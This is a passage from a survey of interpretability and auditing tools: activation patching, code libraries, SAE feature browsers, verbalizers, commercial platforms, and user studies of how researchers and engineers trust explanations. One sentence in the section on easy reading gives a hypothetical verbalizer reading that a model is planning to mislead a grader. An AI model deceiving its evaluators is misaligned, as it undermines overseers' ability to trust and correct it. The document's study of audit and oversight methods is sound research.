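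Auditors need to change the model as well as inspect it, so making it read-only for them would go too far. Activation patching is a temporary edit, and Brundage and colleagues say that higher levels of assurance will probably require auditors to modify the model, for example by fine-tuning it. They also want auditors to test versions without safety guardrails, to find out how bad the worst case could be. Auditors need a protected original and a log of what people did to the copies. Huang and colleagues imagine a tool for auditing hiring decisions that would log the reviewer's concern, the internals examined, the interventions and any alternative explanations, so that someone else could review the work. A copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storage shouldn't be much of an obstacle.

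### Speed and thoroughness

A learner using PatchLens may run a single patch, such as the one at layer 20 that changes "Rome" to "Paris". A researcher might patch every site in the model. With 80 layers, 12 token positions and 100 pairs of prompts about landmarks, that takes 80 × 12 × 100 = 96,000 patches. At half a second per patch, the learner sees the result almost immediately, while the researcher waits more than 13 hours.

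The learner can conclude that copying this one activation was enough to change the answer for this pair of prompts, but not that the model stores cities at layer 20. A site that works for 95% of landmarks would usually produce a success on a single example, but a site that works for 10% of them would sometimes produce one too, especially if the lesson's designer picked an example that works.

The researcher has tested 960 combinations of layer and position on 100 pairs each. If copying at one of these sites changes the answer in 90 pairs, its success rate on similar landmarks is probably between 83% and 94%. Unlike the learner, the researcher can also say where patching had no effect. But a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 48 of the 960 sites even if none mattered, so the researcher should confirm the best sites on new pairs.

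Even 96,000 patches leave a lot untested. They copy in only one direction, so they test sufficiency but not necessity. Testing necessity would take another 96,000 patches. Each patch also changes only one activation, so the sweep could miss information that the model spreads over two sites. Testing every pair of sites would take 46 million patches, or nearly nine months at the same speed. The researcher has to stop somewhere, and where they stop affects the conclusion.

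Verbalizers make the conflict worse because they're slow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that theirs writes about 500 tokens for each activation. They say that describing every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, which would require 5 million tokens of description. They expect that probes and sparse autoencoders might use little enough compute to run on every token during large-scale training. An engineer monitoring a live product would probably choose a probe for the same reason, although someone has to spend time on each false alarm.

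Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost of whole audits at four assurance levels, but stress that their figures are very uncertain. Audits at the lowest level take a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next level takes months and might cost $1 million or more, and the two highest could cost several million dollars a year. At the second level, auditors still assume that the systems they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, which raises the problem of the 1% filter at the scale of a company.

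### Access, confidentiality and independence

Auditors, companies, regulators and the public make conflicting demands of an audit. Auditors want to see the model's weights, its training records and the company's internal decisions. The company wants to protect its trade secrets, and it has a legitimate security concern because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Regulators and the public want an auditor whom the company cannot influence.

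The more familiar conflict is between access and confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments, for example on monitored devices or on the company's premises, where they can test the model without being able to take it away. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems that weren't in production. Full white-box access to all of a company's models belongs to the third of the four levels, which Brundage and colleagues did not consider feasible at the start of 2026. According to *Position*, laws presume that auditors can verify more than their access allows, and outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research rely on access that companies grant voluntarily.

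Access can also threaten independence, because an auditor who works inside a company depends on it for equipment, explanations and permission to continue. Brundage and colleagues therefore say that the secure environment should stop the company from watching or influencing the tests. Interpretability tools also make auditors dependent on the company. The verbalizer that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built starts as a copy of the model it describes, so an outside auditor who wants one needs either the model's weights or a verbalizer built by the company being audited.

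*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns of a serious conflict of interest when one organisation is both auditor and consultant. A firm that used its debugging tool to help an engineer remove a fault would later have to judge whether its own repair had worked. At the third level and above, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

### Conflicts that a second view can remove

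Some of these six conflicts lie in the display. Giving each user their own screen would meet both users' needs without changing the model, the stored measurements or anyone's permissions. The other conflicts lie in the data (which measurements exist and whether they are accurate), the procedure (how people chose, ran and recorded their tests) or the access (who may examine what, and on whose terms). These categories come from analysing the six conflicts, and nobody has tested them as a guide to design.

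| Conflict | What a second view can do | What it cannot do | Where the rest lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy reading and faithfulness | Show the full description beside a summary | Make a false description true | Data |
| Short output and full coverage | Bring back readings that a filter hid | Show readings that nobody took | Data |
| Exploration and repeatability | Separate the result from the log of attempts | Recover attempts that nobody logged | Procedure |
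| Editing and an untouched record | Compare the edited model with a saved original | Recover an original that nobody saved | Procedure |
| Speed and thoroughness | Show a learner one patch from a finished sweep | Turn one patch into a sweep | Data |
| Access, confidentiality and independence | Show the public a redacted report | Admit an auditor or remove the company's influence | Access |

A second view can resolve part of the conflict in every row, but only if the system stores the larger record, because a display can't show data that was never stored. A system that stores what the researcher and the auditor need can therefore also serve the learner and the engineer, but one built around the learner's single patch can't serve the researcher, however good its advanced mode is.

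Displays can affect which data exist. If a tool puts a "run on 100 more pairs" button next to every patch, more learners will run 100 more pairs, which is a good reason to include the button. But the button works by starting new runs that someone has to pay for, so it changes the data as well as the display. If the same button only rearranged old results, the learner would still have just one patch.

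A second view may also fail to resolve a conflict, because people may never open it. A regulator given a clear summary and a link to 100,000 readings will probably read only the summary. The conflict is then over what gets the regulator's attention rather than how short the output should be, and the auditor who writes the summary has to decide. The full readings make it possible to check that decision, but only if someone takes the time to do so.

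Redacted reports are a partial counterexample to the last row of the table. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and publishing a summary or a redacted version. These are two views of the same record, and they settle part of the conflict over confidentiality. But this works only after an auditor has been inside the company, and the public has to trust that auditor about whatever is redacted. The auditor's independence therefore matters more as the company removes more from the public version.

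The conflict over easy reading is harder to classify. A designer could show a verbalizer's paragraph next to the active features from a sparse autoencoder, and a user might notice that they disagree. But the features come from a second measurement with its own errors, so this adds data instead of showing the same data differently. The comparison also can't settle every disagreement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizer's claims were often more specific than the broad concepts that features capture. If a user reads in the paragraph that the model is planning to mislead a grader, but sees only "grading" in the feature list, they can't tell whether the verbalizer found something that the features missed or made it up.

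Faster, cheaper computing could remove some of the conflicts over data. If 96,000 patches took a second, a learner could have the whole sweep, and the conflict between speed and thoroughness would largely disappear for this task. Brundage and colleagues also expect automation to lower the cost of audits, but add that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the savings. Better computing wouldn't help if nobody kept the necessary records or the auditor isn't allowed to see the model.

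## What existing tools expose, and to whom

Existing tools differ greatly in how much of a model they show. A code library gives users almost every number inside a model without explaining them, while a feature browser shows short English labels and a few example texts. Each design suggests what its makers expected users to know and want.

### Code libraries

TransformerLens is a Python library that lets researchers read and change a model's activations. Users need to know how to program and what the parts of a transformer are called. In the quick-start example, one line loads a model and another, `run_with_cache("Hello World")`, runs it on a text and returns the model's scores for the next token and a cache of the activations. To read an activation, the user types the name of a hook, a point in the network where the library can intercept the computation. For instance, `blocks.0.hook_in`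 is the input to the first layer. The result is an array of unlabelled numbers. In Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,304 numbers, so a 12-token prompt gives 27,648 at one layer.

The user can also overwrite these activations, so patching or steering takes only a few lines. But the library won't catch every mistake. For example, `blocks.4.hook_in` and `blocks.4.hook_out` return arrays of the same size from before and after a layer, so an experiment that reads the wrong one will still run.

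Most researchers get open models through Hugging Face, a company that hosts them and maintains the standard code for running them. Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens rewrote every model in a common format, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could cause a bug. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that version 3.0, released on 17 April, instead runs the original model and adds hooks around it. It supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models at launch, whereas version 2.0 had started with roughly two dozen model families.

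The new version also changed a default that can affect results. Version 2 adjusted a model's weights while loading them, which altered the activations but not the predicted probabilities. The new loading function leaves the weights unchanged by default, so researchers whose analysis depends on the adjustments have to switch them back on, according to the TransformerLens migration guide. Someone who misses this step when updating an old experiment could get different activations and mistake the difference for a finding.

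NNsight has always run the original models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman et al., 2024) introduced it together with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a remote service that keeps large models loaded on shared hardware. The user writes an experiment in PyTorch, the usual Python library for neural networks, and NNsight turns it into a graph of the steps to carry out. According to the paper's project page, the same code can run on the user's own computer or remotely. Researchers can therefore study models too large for their own machines. But NDIF only offers models with public weights, so it doesn't help an outside auditor who needs access to a closed model.

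Running a model's original code means working with its developers' names for its parts, which differ between models. The layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama. Updates from Hugging Face can also break experiments without anyone noticing. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes an update that changed the output of Llama and Qwen layers from a bundle of items to a single array. Code that selected the first item in the bundle could then get the first text in the array instead, with no error message.

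Dumas built nnterp on top of NNsight to address both problems. It uses the same names across more than 50 model variants and runs tests each time it loads a model, such as checking whether an intervention changes the output. These tests caught the Hugging Face change on the first day, though Dumas describes them as sanity checks, not proof that the code is correct. The library also includes the logit lens and steering. Dumas presented nnterp as a way to get consistent names without rewriting the models, and TransformerLens now offers that too. NNsight is at version 0.8.4 on PyPI, and developers usually keep version numbers below 1.0 while they still expect to change how a library works.

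### Feature pages and attribution graphs

Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up SAE features without writing code. Each feature page shows a label and examples of text that activate the feature. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen et al., 2025) describes how these were produced for Gemma-2-2b. Neuronpedia measured every feature on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each and kept examples at several levels of activation. GPT-4o-mini then wrote each feature's label based on the passages that activated it most strongly.

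The passages contain about 4.7 million tokens, so a concept that comes up once per million tokens would appear only about five times. Readers need to know what a feature is and how far to trust its label. The weaker examples help them check whether the label still fits when the feature is only slightly active.

Neuronpedia has since expanded beyond feature pages. The menu on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, now includes steering, natural language autoencoders and Circuit Tracer, which draws attribution graphs. According to Huang and colleagues, Circuit Tracer users can trace a circuit through the graph, edit activations and see how the edits affect later computation and the model's behaviour.

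A feature page shows texts for a chosen feature, while an attribution graph shows the features that contributed to a given output. The graph is a better fit for the engineer whose travel app puts the Colosseum in Paris, because they can start from the wrong answer instead of guessing which concept to search for. But they still have to work out which of the many nodes matter, and the graph is approximate and incomplete.

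### Finding the features for "plant"

Suppose a researcher wants to find the features tied to plants in Gemma-2-2b. The model has 26 layers, and Google's Gemma Scope project has published an SAE with 16,384 features for each layer, or 425,984 features in total.

With a library, the researcher would search for features by activation. They might write 20 sentences about plants and 20 similar sentences about other things, run all 40 through the model and save the activations after one layer. At 15 tokens per sentence, that gives 600 activations. The researcher then loads the SAE for that layer, which converts each activation x into feature strengths z = f(Wx + b), where W and b are learned in training and f sets most of the strengths to zero. The result is a 600 × 16,384 table with about 9.8 million values. For each feature, the researcher subtracts its average strength on the other sentences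 from its average on the plant sentences, then sorts the features by the difference. They repeat this for the other 25 layers.

The top of the list will probably include a feature for plants, but might also include one for gardens or being outdoors if the plant sentences differ from the others in those ways. The researcher would need new sentences to separate these, including some about factories, which are also called plants. They could then steer the model with the best candidate and compare the result with that of steering along a random direction of the same size. All of this takes programming, and the researcher has to think of each test.

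ConceptViz, a visual tool for exploring SAE features, starts from labels instead. Li and colleagues describe an expert who used it for this same task:

1. The expert typed "plant". The tool suggested a longer query, "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture", which matched more labels.
2. The tool compared the query with the label of every feature and ranked the layers. The expert chose the SAE for layer 4.
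3. A map showed that layer's features in groups, with the matching ones highlighted. The expert zoomed in and chose feature 983, "references to plants and plant-related topics".
4. A details panel listed the words that the feature makes more likely and plotted sample texts by how strongly they activated it and how well they matched its label. One text had high activation but a poor match, and it used "plant" to mean a factory.
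5. The expert typed new text containing the word and saw how active the feature was on each token.
6. Finally, the expert steered the model on a prompt about a beautiful garden. Strengthening the feature produced more botanical words, while suppressing it moved the text towards surroundings and emotions.

The expert concluded that the feature responds to the word "plant" as well as to its botanical meaning, which the label hadn't made clear. They didn't have to write any code, but they had to understand layers, features and steering.

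The main weakness of this route is that it depends on labels. To rank the layers, ConceptViz takes the 10, 100 and 1,000 features whose labels best match the query. It ranks the layers by how many features they contain from each set, then averages each layer's three ranks. For a query about plants, the result depends on how many of a layer's features have plant-related labels, which may differ from how well the layer represents plants. If GPT-4o-mini mislabelled the best plant feature, the search could miss it. The library search would not have this problem because it doesn't use labels.

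Li and colleagues partly remedy this by letting users click on a word to see other features that are active on it, whatever their labels. In a second example, about superheroes, an expert clicked on names such as "Superman" and found feature 9638, which was also active for Harry Potter but not for Hercules. The expert decided that it represented characters from entertainment franchises, while feature 6610 represented heroes in general. A few names are weak evidence for that distinction, and someone using a software library could test hundreds.

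Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz on 12 computer science students who had done some research on language models and already knew about SAEs. The students' average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, with ease of learning rated lowest. One student asked for an overview of the transformer architecture, which suggests that even this group found some of the background difficult. Li and colleagues report these opinions but not whether the students found the right features, and they acknowledge that novices might have problems the study missed.

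Another tool, the SAE Semantic Explorer, is better suited to comparing many concepts than to finding one. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) loaded a list of 1,448 concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. The tool uses Neuronpedia to find features with matching labels and shows how many of the concepts are found at each layer. It has no steering, so users need another tool to test whether a feature affects the output.

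Yan and colleagues' tool maps features by the similarity of their vectors, which is more informative about the model than mapping them by the similarity of their labels' meanings, as ConceptViz does. But a flat map of vectors with thousands of dimensions distorts distances, and two features for "music album" that were neighbours in the original space ended up apart on the map. Yan and colleagues therefore added a second view, which covers the features with overlapping balls, draws each ball as a dot and connects two dots if their balls share a feature. One ball contained sugar, honey and bee, on the border between food and animals. The tool still relies on labels to find features, and a search for "fox" kept returning features about Fox News.

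### Who the interfaces are for

Huang and colleagues sorted eleven interfaces by their four dimensions (the last column combines interaction, target and referent):

| Interface | Purpose | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner (lay users) | Auditing and control | Inspect and steer activations that represent information about the user |
| Neural Transparency (lay users) | Decision support | Inspect activations that represent the model's behaviour |
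| Multi-Turn Neural Transparency (lay users) | Decision support | Inspect activations that represent the model's behaviour |
| Assistant Axis | Auditing and control | Edit activations that represent the model's behaviour |
| Goodfire Ember | Auditing and control | Inspect and steer activations that represent concepts or behaviour |
| Circuit Tracer | Mechanistic understanding | Inspect and edit circuits and components that represent computations or behaviour |
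| GAN Dissect | Mechanistic understanding and control | Inspect and edit components that represent concepts |
| GAN Paint | Control | Inspect and edit components that represent concepts |
| ConceptViz | Sensemaking | Inspect and steer activations that represent concepts |
| Concept Explorer | Sensemaking | Inspect activations that represent concepts |
| SAE Semantic Explorer | Sensemaking | Inspect activations that represent concepts |

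Only three of the eleven tools are for lay users. TalkTuner lets people see and change what a chatbot has inferred about them, and the two versions of Neural Transparency display a chatbot's personality traits.

Huang and colleagues also claim that auditors and safety researchers benefit most from existing interfaces, but their table barely supports this. Only three rows list auditing as a purpose. Besides TalkTuner, they are Assistant Axis, which shows a chat with and without a limit on how far the model can drift from its usual manner, and Ember, from the company Goodfire. Circuit Tracer is one of their main examples of a tool for auditors and safety researchers, but the table lists mechanistic understanding as its only purpose.

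This is partly because they treat auditors and safety researchers as one group. They say these tools often exist to test hypotheses quickly and refine a researcher's intuition, which is research rather than auditing. Their choice of interfaces may also matter, because none of the eleven is an activation verbalizer. They note elsewhere that expert auditors are the main users of interfaces with verbalizers, so including a few would make the claim look stronger.

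Some of the classifications are debatable too. Huang and colleagues put ConceptViz under sensemaking, which is about understanding something other than the model. But Li and colleagues designed it for experts who want to explore concepts inside language models, which sounds more like mechanistic understanding. The same is true of the SAE Semantic Explorer. Moving both would raise the number of tools for mechanistic understanding from two to four, compared with three for auditing.

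The subtitle of the PatchLens paper by Lincroft and colleagues, *Adapting Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques for Non-Expert Audiences*, implies that existing versions are for researchers and other experts. The table fits this better, since eight of the eleven interfaces are for experts and most of those seem to be for research. With PatchLens, an instructor can choose the prompts, layer and position for a lesson and check in advance that the experiment works, whereas ConceptViz leaves these choices to the user.

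A June 2025 survey also gives reason to doubt that existing tools serve auditors well. Lee and colleagues reviewed nearly 70 works on interpretation and safety and concluded that researchers had hardly explored how to present results to people making safety-critical decisions. They found no tool that let users ask questions about safety-related interpretations in conversation. Activation oracles, which came later, partly fill this gap.

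### Clarity, a commercial interface

Guide Labs launched a platform called Clarity on 3 June 2026. Unlike the tools in the table, it requires users to switch to a different model to get better explanations. That model is Steerling-8B, a language model that the company built to be interpretable from the start. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts that people can understand and to its training data.

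Clarity lets users see the concepts behind an output, trace the output to training data, and strengthen or suppress concepts without changing the prompt, according to Guide Labs' *Introducing Clarity*. Tracing an output to the input wasn't ready at launch, although the company had said in February that the model could do this. Guide Labs is seeking partner companies that want interpretable AI for their fields, so the intended users are probably engineers and product teams. They can work with named concepts without choosing a layer or an SAE.

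In one demonstration, Guide Labs suppressed a concept in a hiring chatbot, and the chatbot's output became gender-neutral. The company says this makes it more confident that the chatbot can support hiring. But neutral wording doesn't prove that the chatbot treats men and women equally. A better test would be to change only the name on an application and see whether the rating changes. The examples also come from the company itself and cover only its own model. An engineer whose travel app runs on Llama would have to replace the model to use Clarity, which is a large change to make over one wrong answer about the Colosseum.

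### Intended users and actual users

A tool's stated audience is weak evidence of who uses it. Li and colleagues built ConceptViz for experts and tested it on students, one of whom suggested it could also appeal to language model enthusiasts. Anyone can open a Neuronpedia page, and an auditor can use Circuit Tracer even though Huang and colleagues don't list auditing as its purpose. Some auditors may write their own tests with TransformerLens instead of using visual interfaces, which would make the small number of auditing interfaces less worrying than it looks.

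A tool's features are also weak evidence of what people do with it. TransformerLens can load 9,000 models, but most of its users might study the same five. ConceptViz has a steering panel, and the students rated it highly after a guided session, but nobody has reported how often people open it in their own work. In April 2026, Larson announced a survey of TransformerLens users, which could provide some answers but wouldn't reach auditors who tried the library and gave up, or those who never had the programming skills to start.

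## Interviews and pilot studies with researchers and engineers

Few researchers have observed people using tools that expose a model's internals. Lincroft and colleagues point out that almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability output comes from other methods, mostly those that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Two small studies from 2026 are exceptions, and participants in one of them could change the model as well as inspect it.

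### Four steps from a prediction to a test

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied whether people reason differently about a model's mistakes once they can steer it. They interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers while the participants used SemanticLens, a web tool for investigating vision models, to examine CLIP. CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so it can classify a photograph by picking the best match from a list of labels.

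SemanticLens has a four-step workflow, which Labarta and colleagues illustrate with a photograph of a woman who is a doctor:

1. The user looks at the prediction. CLIP gave "nurse" 53% and "doctor" 42%.
2. The user reviews a list of SAE features, ranked by their estimated influence on the prediction. Each has a short description and example images. The list included "stethoscope" and "woman".
3. The user forms a hypothesis, such as that the "woman" feature is pushing the model towards "nurse".
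4. The user tests it by switching the feature off and running the model again. "Nurse" fell to 5% and "doctor" rose to 85%.

In the second step, the tool estimates a feature's influence by multiplying its activation a by ∂y/∂a, the rate at which the score y for a label changes as a changes. This is only an estimate, like the arrows in an attribution graph, so a highly ranked feature may not have a large effect. The fourth step measures the effect directly, using a slider for each feature. The slider runs from −1 to 1, and setting it to m changes the activation to a(1 + m). The "woman" feature had an activation of 3.3, so its slider could set the activation anywhere from 0 to 6.6.

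Each session lasted about 40 minutes, and participants thought aloud as they worked on two known faults, with two images for each. In the first, writing on an image overrode what the image showed, so the model mistook a banana for a zebra. In the second, the model assigned women lower-status jobs than men. For each fault, participants first saw only the ranked features and then got the sliders.

| Result | Writing on the image | Gender bias |
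|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average attempts needed | 2.1 | 1.5 |

### Correct answers without a diagnosis

Everyone corrected both faults, but in three of the sixteen cases the participant hadn't identified the responsible feature. One participant never worked out that the writing was the problem and moved sliders until the answer was right, which took four attempts. Another strengthened the features for bananas and cities until the model answered "Banana" and "Berlin", which might well have worked whatever had caused the wrong answers.

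These cases are a problem for Barez's view that a successful repair is the best evidence for an explanation, because a repair to one image can succeed without any explanation. The evidence would be stronger if the same change also corrected images the participant hadn't seen, but the sessions didn't include that test.

The perfect score is also weak evidence of how people would do on harder faults, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. The writing on the banana was easy to see, and the tool displayed the correct label next to each image. One participant doubted that steering would add much beyond such obvious cases and asked for a fault they couldn't work out on their own. The sample is also small. Even if the eight participants were a random sample of engineers and researchers, their perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of about 63%.

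Participants needed fewer attempts on the second task, but they all did the tasks in the same order, and most found the second one easier. The averages therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from learning to use the tool.

### Reasoning, trust and perceived risks

When they could see only the ranked features, all eight participants guessed how the features related to the predictions. One said the model had probably recognised the text. Once they had the sliders, all eight completed at least one causal test, and six stated a hypothesis before moving a slider.

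Participants' reasons for trusting the tool also changed. Early on, two expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible. After steering, six based their trust on how the model had responded. One participant was in both groups, first praising the explanations for matching the picture and later the chance to verify a hypothesis. But participants always practiced without steering first, so Labarta and colleagues don't attribute the change to steering alone.

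A test gives users a better reason to trust a feature than a plausible label does, but it shows less than they may think. Suppose the feature called "woman" actually responds to long hair. Switching it off could still turn "nurse" into "doctor" in this photograph, and the user would think this confirmed a gender bias. The test shows only that the feature affected the answer, not that its description is correct. SemanticLens produces the description by comparing the images that most activate the feature with a list of text labels. Four participants found the descriptions confusing, while seven valued the example images.

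Five participants mentioned limits to their causal claims without prompting, which Labarta and colleagues take as a sign of well-calibrated reasoning, but two of the quotations suggest poorer calibration. One participant overstated the evidence by calling a single successful correction "a proof for the hypothesis". Another said that the slider and the output were only correlated, which understates the evidence because moving the slider is an intervention.

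Most participants looked for causes of the error and tried to remove them. Seven suppressed suspicious features, and two strengthened features for the right answer. One did both, cutting "zebra" from 72% to 11% and then raising "banana" to 80%. The interface may have encouraged suppression because it ranked features by their contribution to the wrong prediction. If so, the results partly reflect the layout of SemanticLens rather than how engineers naturally debug.

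Seven participants named at least one risk when the interviewers asked about concerns. Three worried that changing one feature might disturb others, and two worried that steering too hard could make the model worse overall. Three pointed out that correcting one image doesn't show that the correction will work on others. One of these wanted results for a whole test set, and another wouldn't use the method in medicine without evidence that it was robust.

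Participants also misunderstood what the slider did. Only one knew that it scaled a feature's activation. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and one compared it to fine-tuning. An engineer who mistakes steering for an edit to the weights could believe they had repaired the model when they had only changed one answer. Labarta and colleagues suggest adding tooltips or animations that show how the slider works.

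### Exploring a news classifier

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for examining models that sort texts into categories. It starts from all of a model's errors at once, rather than from one wrong answer, as SemanticLens does. The example model labels news articles as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. The SAE has 6,144 features, eight of which can be active on any token, so a 50-token article can activate up to 400 of them. The tool therefore has to help users decide which features to look at.

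The tool ranks features by how often the model makes a particular error when they are active. The user chooses a predicted label and a true label, such as Business and Sci/Tech. For each feature, the tool calculates the percentage of articles activating it that the model labelled Business when the correct label was Sci/Tech. If a feature is active in 200 articles and the model makes this error on 30 of them, the feature scores 15%. A feature that is active in only two articles, both with the error, would score 100% and go to the top of the list, so the table also shows how often each feature is active.

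Five doctoral students tried the tool in two-hour video calls. All did research related to interpretability or explainability and knew about SAEs. After a tutorial and some practice, they had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier freely, and then gave feedback.

The students generally found the rankings helpful and clear. They were less sure how to rank features by overall error rate, and it wasn't obvious that reversing the order would show where the model did best. The short excerpts were a more serious problem. For each example, the tool showed the token with the highest activation and a few tokens around it, but the students often wanted to see the whole article. Some found features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable. Without the full text, they couldn't tell whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong.

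The excerpts also made it harder for the students to check their interpretations. SAEfarer has a box where users can enter text and see whether a feature activates. But someone who copies an excerpt into the box may get different activations, because the model no longer has the rest of the article. The user might then reject a correct interpretation. Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that users need better ways to test whether they have understood a feature.

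Another problem is that the rankings treat weak and strong activations alike. One feature's strongest examples were all about the space shuttle, but its weaker ones included a sentence in which someone was "shuttled" somewhere. If the model mislabelled the article containing that sentence, the error would count against the space shuttle feature. The rankings also show only correlations, and SAEfarer has no sliders for testing whether a feature caused the errors.

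Most of the students wanted to see every feature that was active on a given text, and three wanted to search for features by token. ConceptViz already lets users click on a word to see which features are active on it, so this request would be fairly easy to meet. Complaints about the SAE itself would be harder to address, because a better display can't improve the features. Some features had no clear meaning, and one student said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

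The students' scores on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire, ranged from 70 to 90 out of 100, with an average of 79, which counts as "Good". The scale measures how easy they found the tool to use. The exploration couldn't test whether their conclusions about the classifier were right, because it had no planted fault and no correct answer.

Five people are enough to find common problems. A random group of five has an 83% chance of including someone affected by a problem that 30% of users have, but only a 41% chance if 10% of users have it. These five weren't a random group, and Kerrigan and colleagues note that professionals who work with text classifiers might explore a model differently.

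### Over-trust among data scientists

The best evidence that technical users can trust explanations too much comes from an older study, *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven people at a large technology company a dataset, a model and one of two tools for explaining the model. The model predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants, who included researchers and applied data scientists, used the tool to explore the data and the model and answered questions about them.

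One tool used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input and is simple enough to plot directly. The other used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Neither shows a neural network's activations, so the study's results may not fully apply to newer tools.

Kaur and colleagues built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which created an artificial jump in predicted income at that age. Four of the eleven participants noticed it. Only one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three different names. On average, participants found between two and three of the six problems, but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and admitted not knowing the reason, but decided that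 it "makes sense" because the chart showed it. Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

A survey of 197 data scientists then tested whether people would notice false explanations. Half of the conditions showed the real charts. In the others, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw the false charts had less confidence in the model, but they weren't measurably less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model just as ready for release. Across all conditions, about two thirds of respondents rated the model favourably for release, and few voiced any suspicion. More experienced data scientists were less prone to this bias.

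In a later experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tried to remedy this by adding interactive elements, which designers often use to make people think more carefully. These didn't help the practitioners in the experiment.

SemanticLens is interactive too, yet its participants seemed more careful than those in the 2020 survey. There are at least three possible reasons. Steering can contradict a user's guess, which a chart usually can't. The interviewers also asked directly about risks, which makes people more likely to mention them. And the participants saw only genuine explanations, so nobody knows whether they would have caught a false one.

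A future study could separate these explanations by repeating the 2020 manipulation in SemanticLens. Half of the participants would see features with swapped descriptions, such as the feature for "woman" labelled "stethoscope". If steering protects people from over-trust, these participants should notice that it makes little sense for the model to become more likely to answer "doctor" when they switch off "stethoscope"; otherwise, they will invent a reason for it. The 2026 interviews show that people can use steering to test an idea, but not that it protects them from over-trust.

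### Experts as "perpetual intermediates"

*From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) used interviews with 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company to study how people learn interpretability methods at work. Although their tasks varied, the practitioners had nearly identical difficulties with the methods. These came from deciding what problem to investigate, the social nature of the work and the lack of standard practices across teams. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) had similarly described interpretability work in industry as cooperation between people in different roles.

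Seven practitioners then examined early design ideas. The study concluded that people who called themselves experts were "perpetual intermediates", who could benefit from regular teaching within their normal work, whatever their experience. This is a reason not to remove all the explanations from an interface for experts.

The SemanticLens interviews fit this conclusion. Seven of the eight participants were new to steering and, unsurprisingly, most of them misunderstood the slider. But the only participant who understood it was one of those seven. This is a single case, but it suggests that experience with a method doesn't guarantee an understanding of each tool that uses it. Likewise, the SAEfarer students knew what SAEs were but still needed help with the ranking controls.

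The newer studies also report a difficulty that more teaching wouldn't fix. In 2023, the problems came largely from the users and their organisations. The students who tried SAEfarer also blamed the method, because some features had no clear meaning to learn.

### Comparing researchers and engineers

None of these studies directly compares researchers with engineers. Labarta and colleagues recruited both but don't report the two groups' results separately. The SAEfarer students were all researchers, and the 2020 study treated its participants as one group of data scientists. Any comparison therefore has to draw on studies that used different tools and tasks.

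People asked to correct a fault wanted quick feedback and evidence that the correction would hold elsewhere. One SemanticLens participant proposed a global score so that users could decide whether fixing one prediction was worth its effects on all the others. People asked to explore a model wanted more context, groups of related features and a better SAE. These different requests could come from the tasks just as easily as from the participants' jobs as engineers or researchers, since a researcher who had to fix a misclassified banana might also ask for a global score.

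The two sets of requests overlap. SemanticLens can test causes, but only on one image at a time, while SAEfarer covers a whole dataset but can't test causes. A tool that combined them would let the user switch off a feature, rerun the model on every labelled example and compare the errors before and after. Suppose that switching off "woman" corrected 40 photographs of doctors but caused 60 new errors elsewhere. The engineer would know not to use the correction, and the researcher could study the 60 new errors to see what else the feature does.

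Such a tool would need labelled data and more computing time, and it would still measure only the effects that the dataset covered. But researchers and engineers could use the same measurements. At least for these requests, the two groups seem to differ more in how they use the results than in what they need the system to compute.

### Missing evidence and missing participants

These studies mostly report what people said they liked or wanted. Labarta and colleagues know of only two earlier studies that measured how steering affects users. In the ConceptViz study, students reported how usable they found the tool. In the other, 190 people rated the emotion in text from a steered language model. They could perceive the intended emotions, but the text became less coherent when the steering was too strong. Neither study measured whether steering helps anyone do a job better.

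The 2026 studies don't measure this either, because neither had a comparison group. A study could fairly easily give one group of engineers SemanticLens and another only the images and the model's answers, then count how many faults each group fixed. With faults as visible as writing on a banana, the group without SemanticLens might do nearly as well. The study by Kaur and colleagues did compare conditions, but the tools it tested are now old and don't work with activations.

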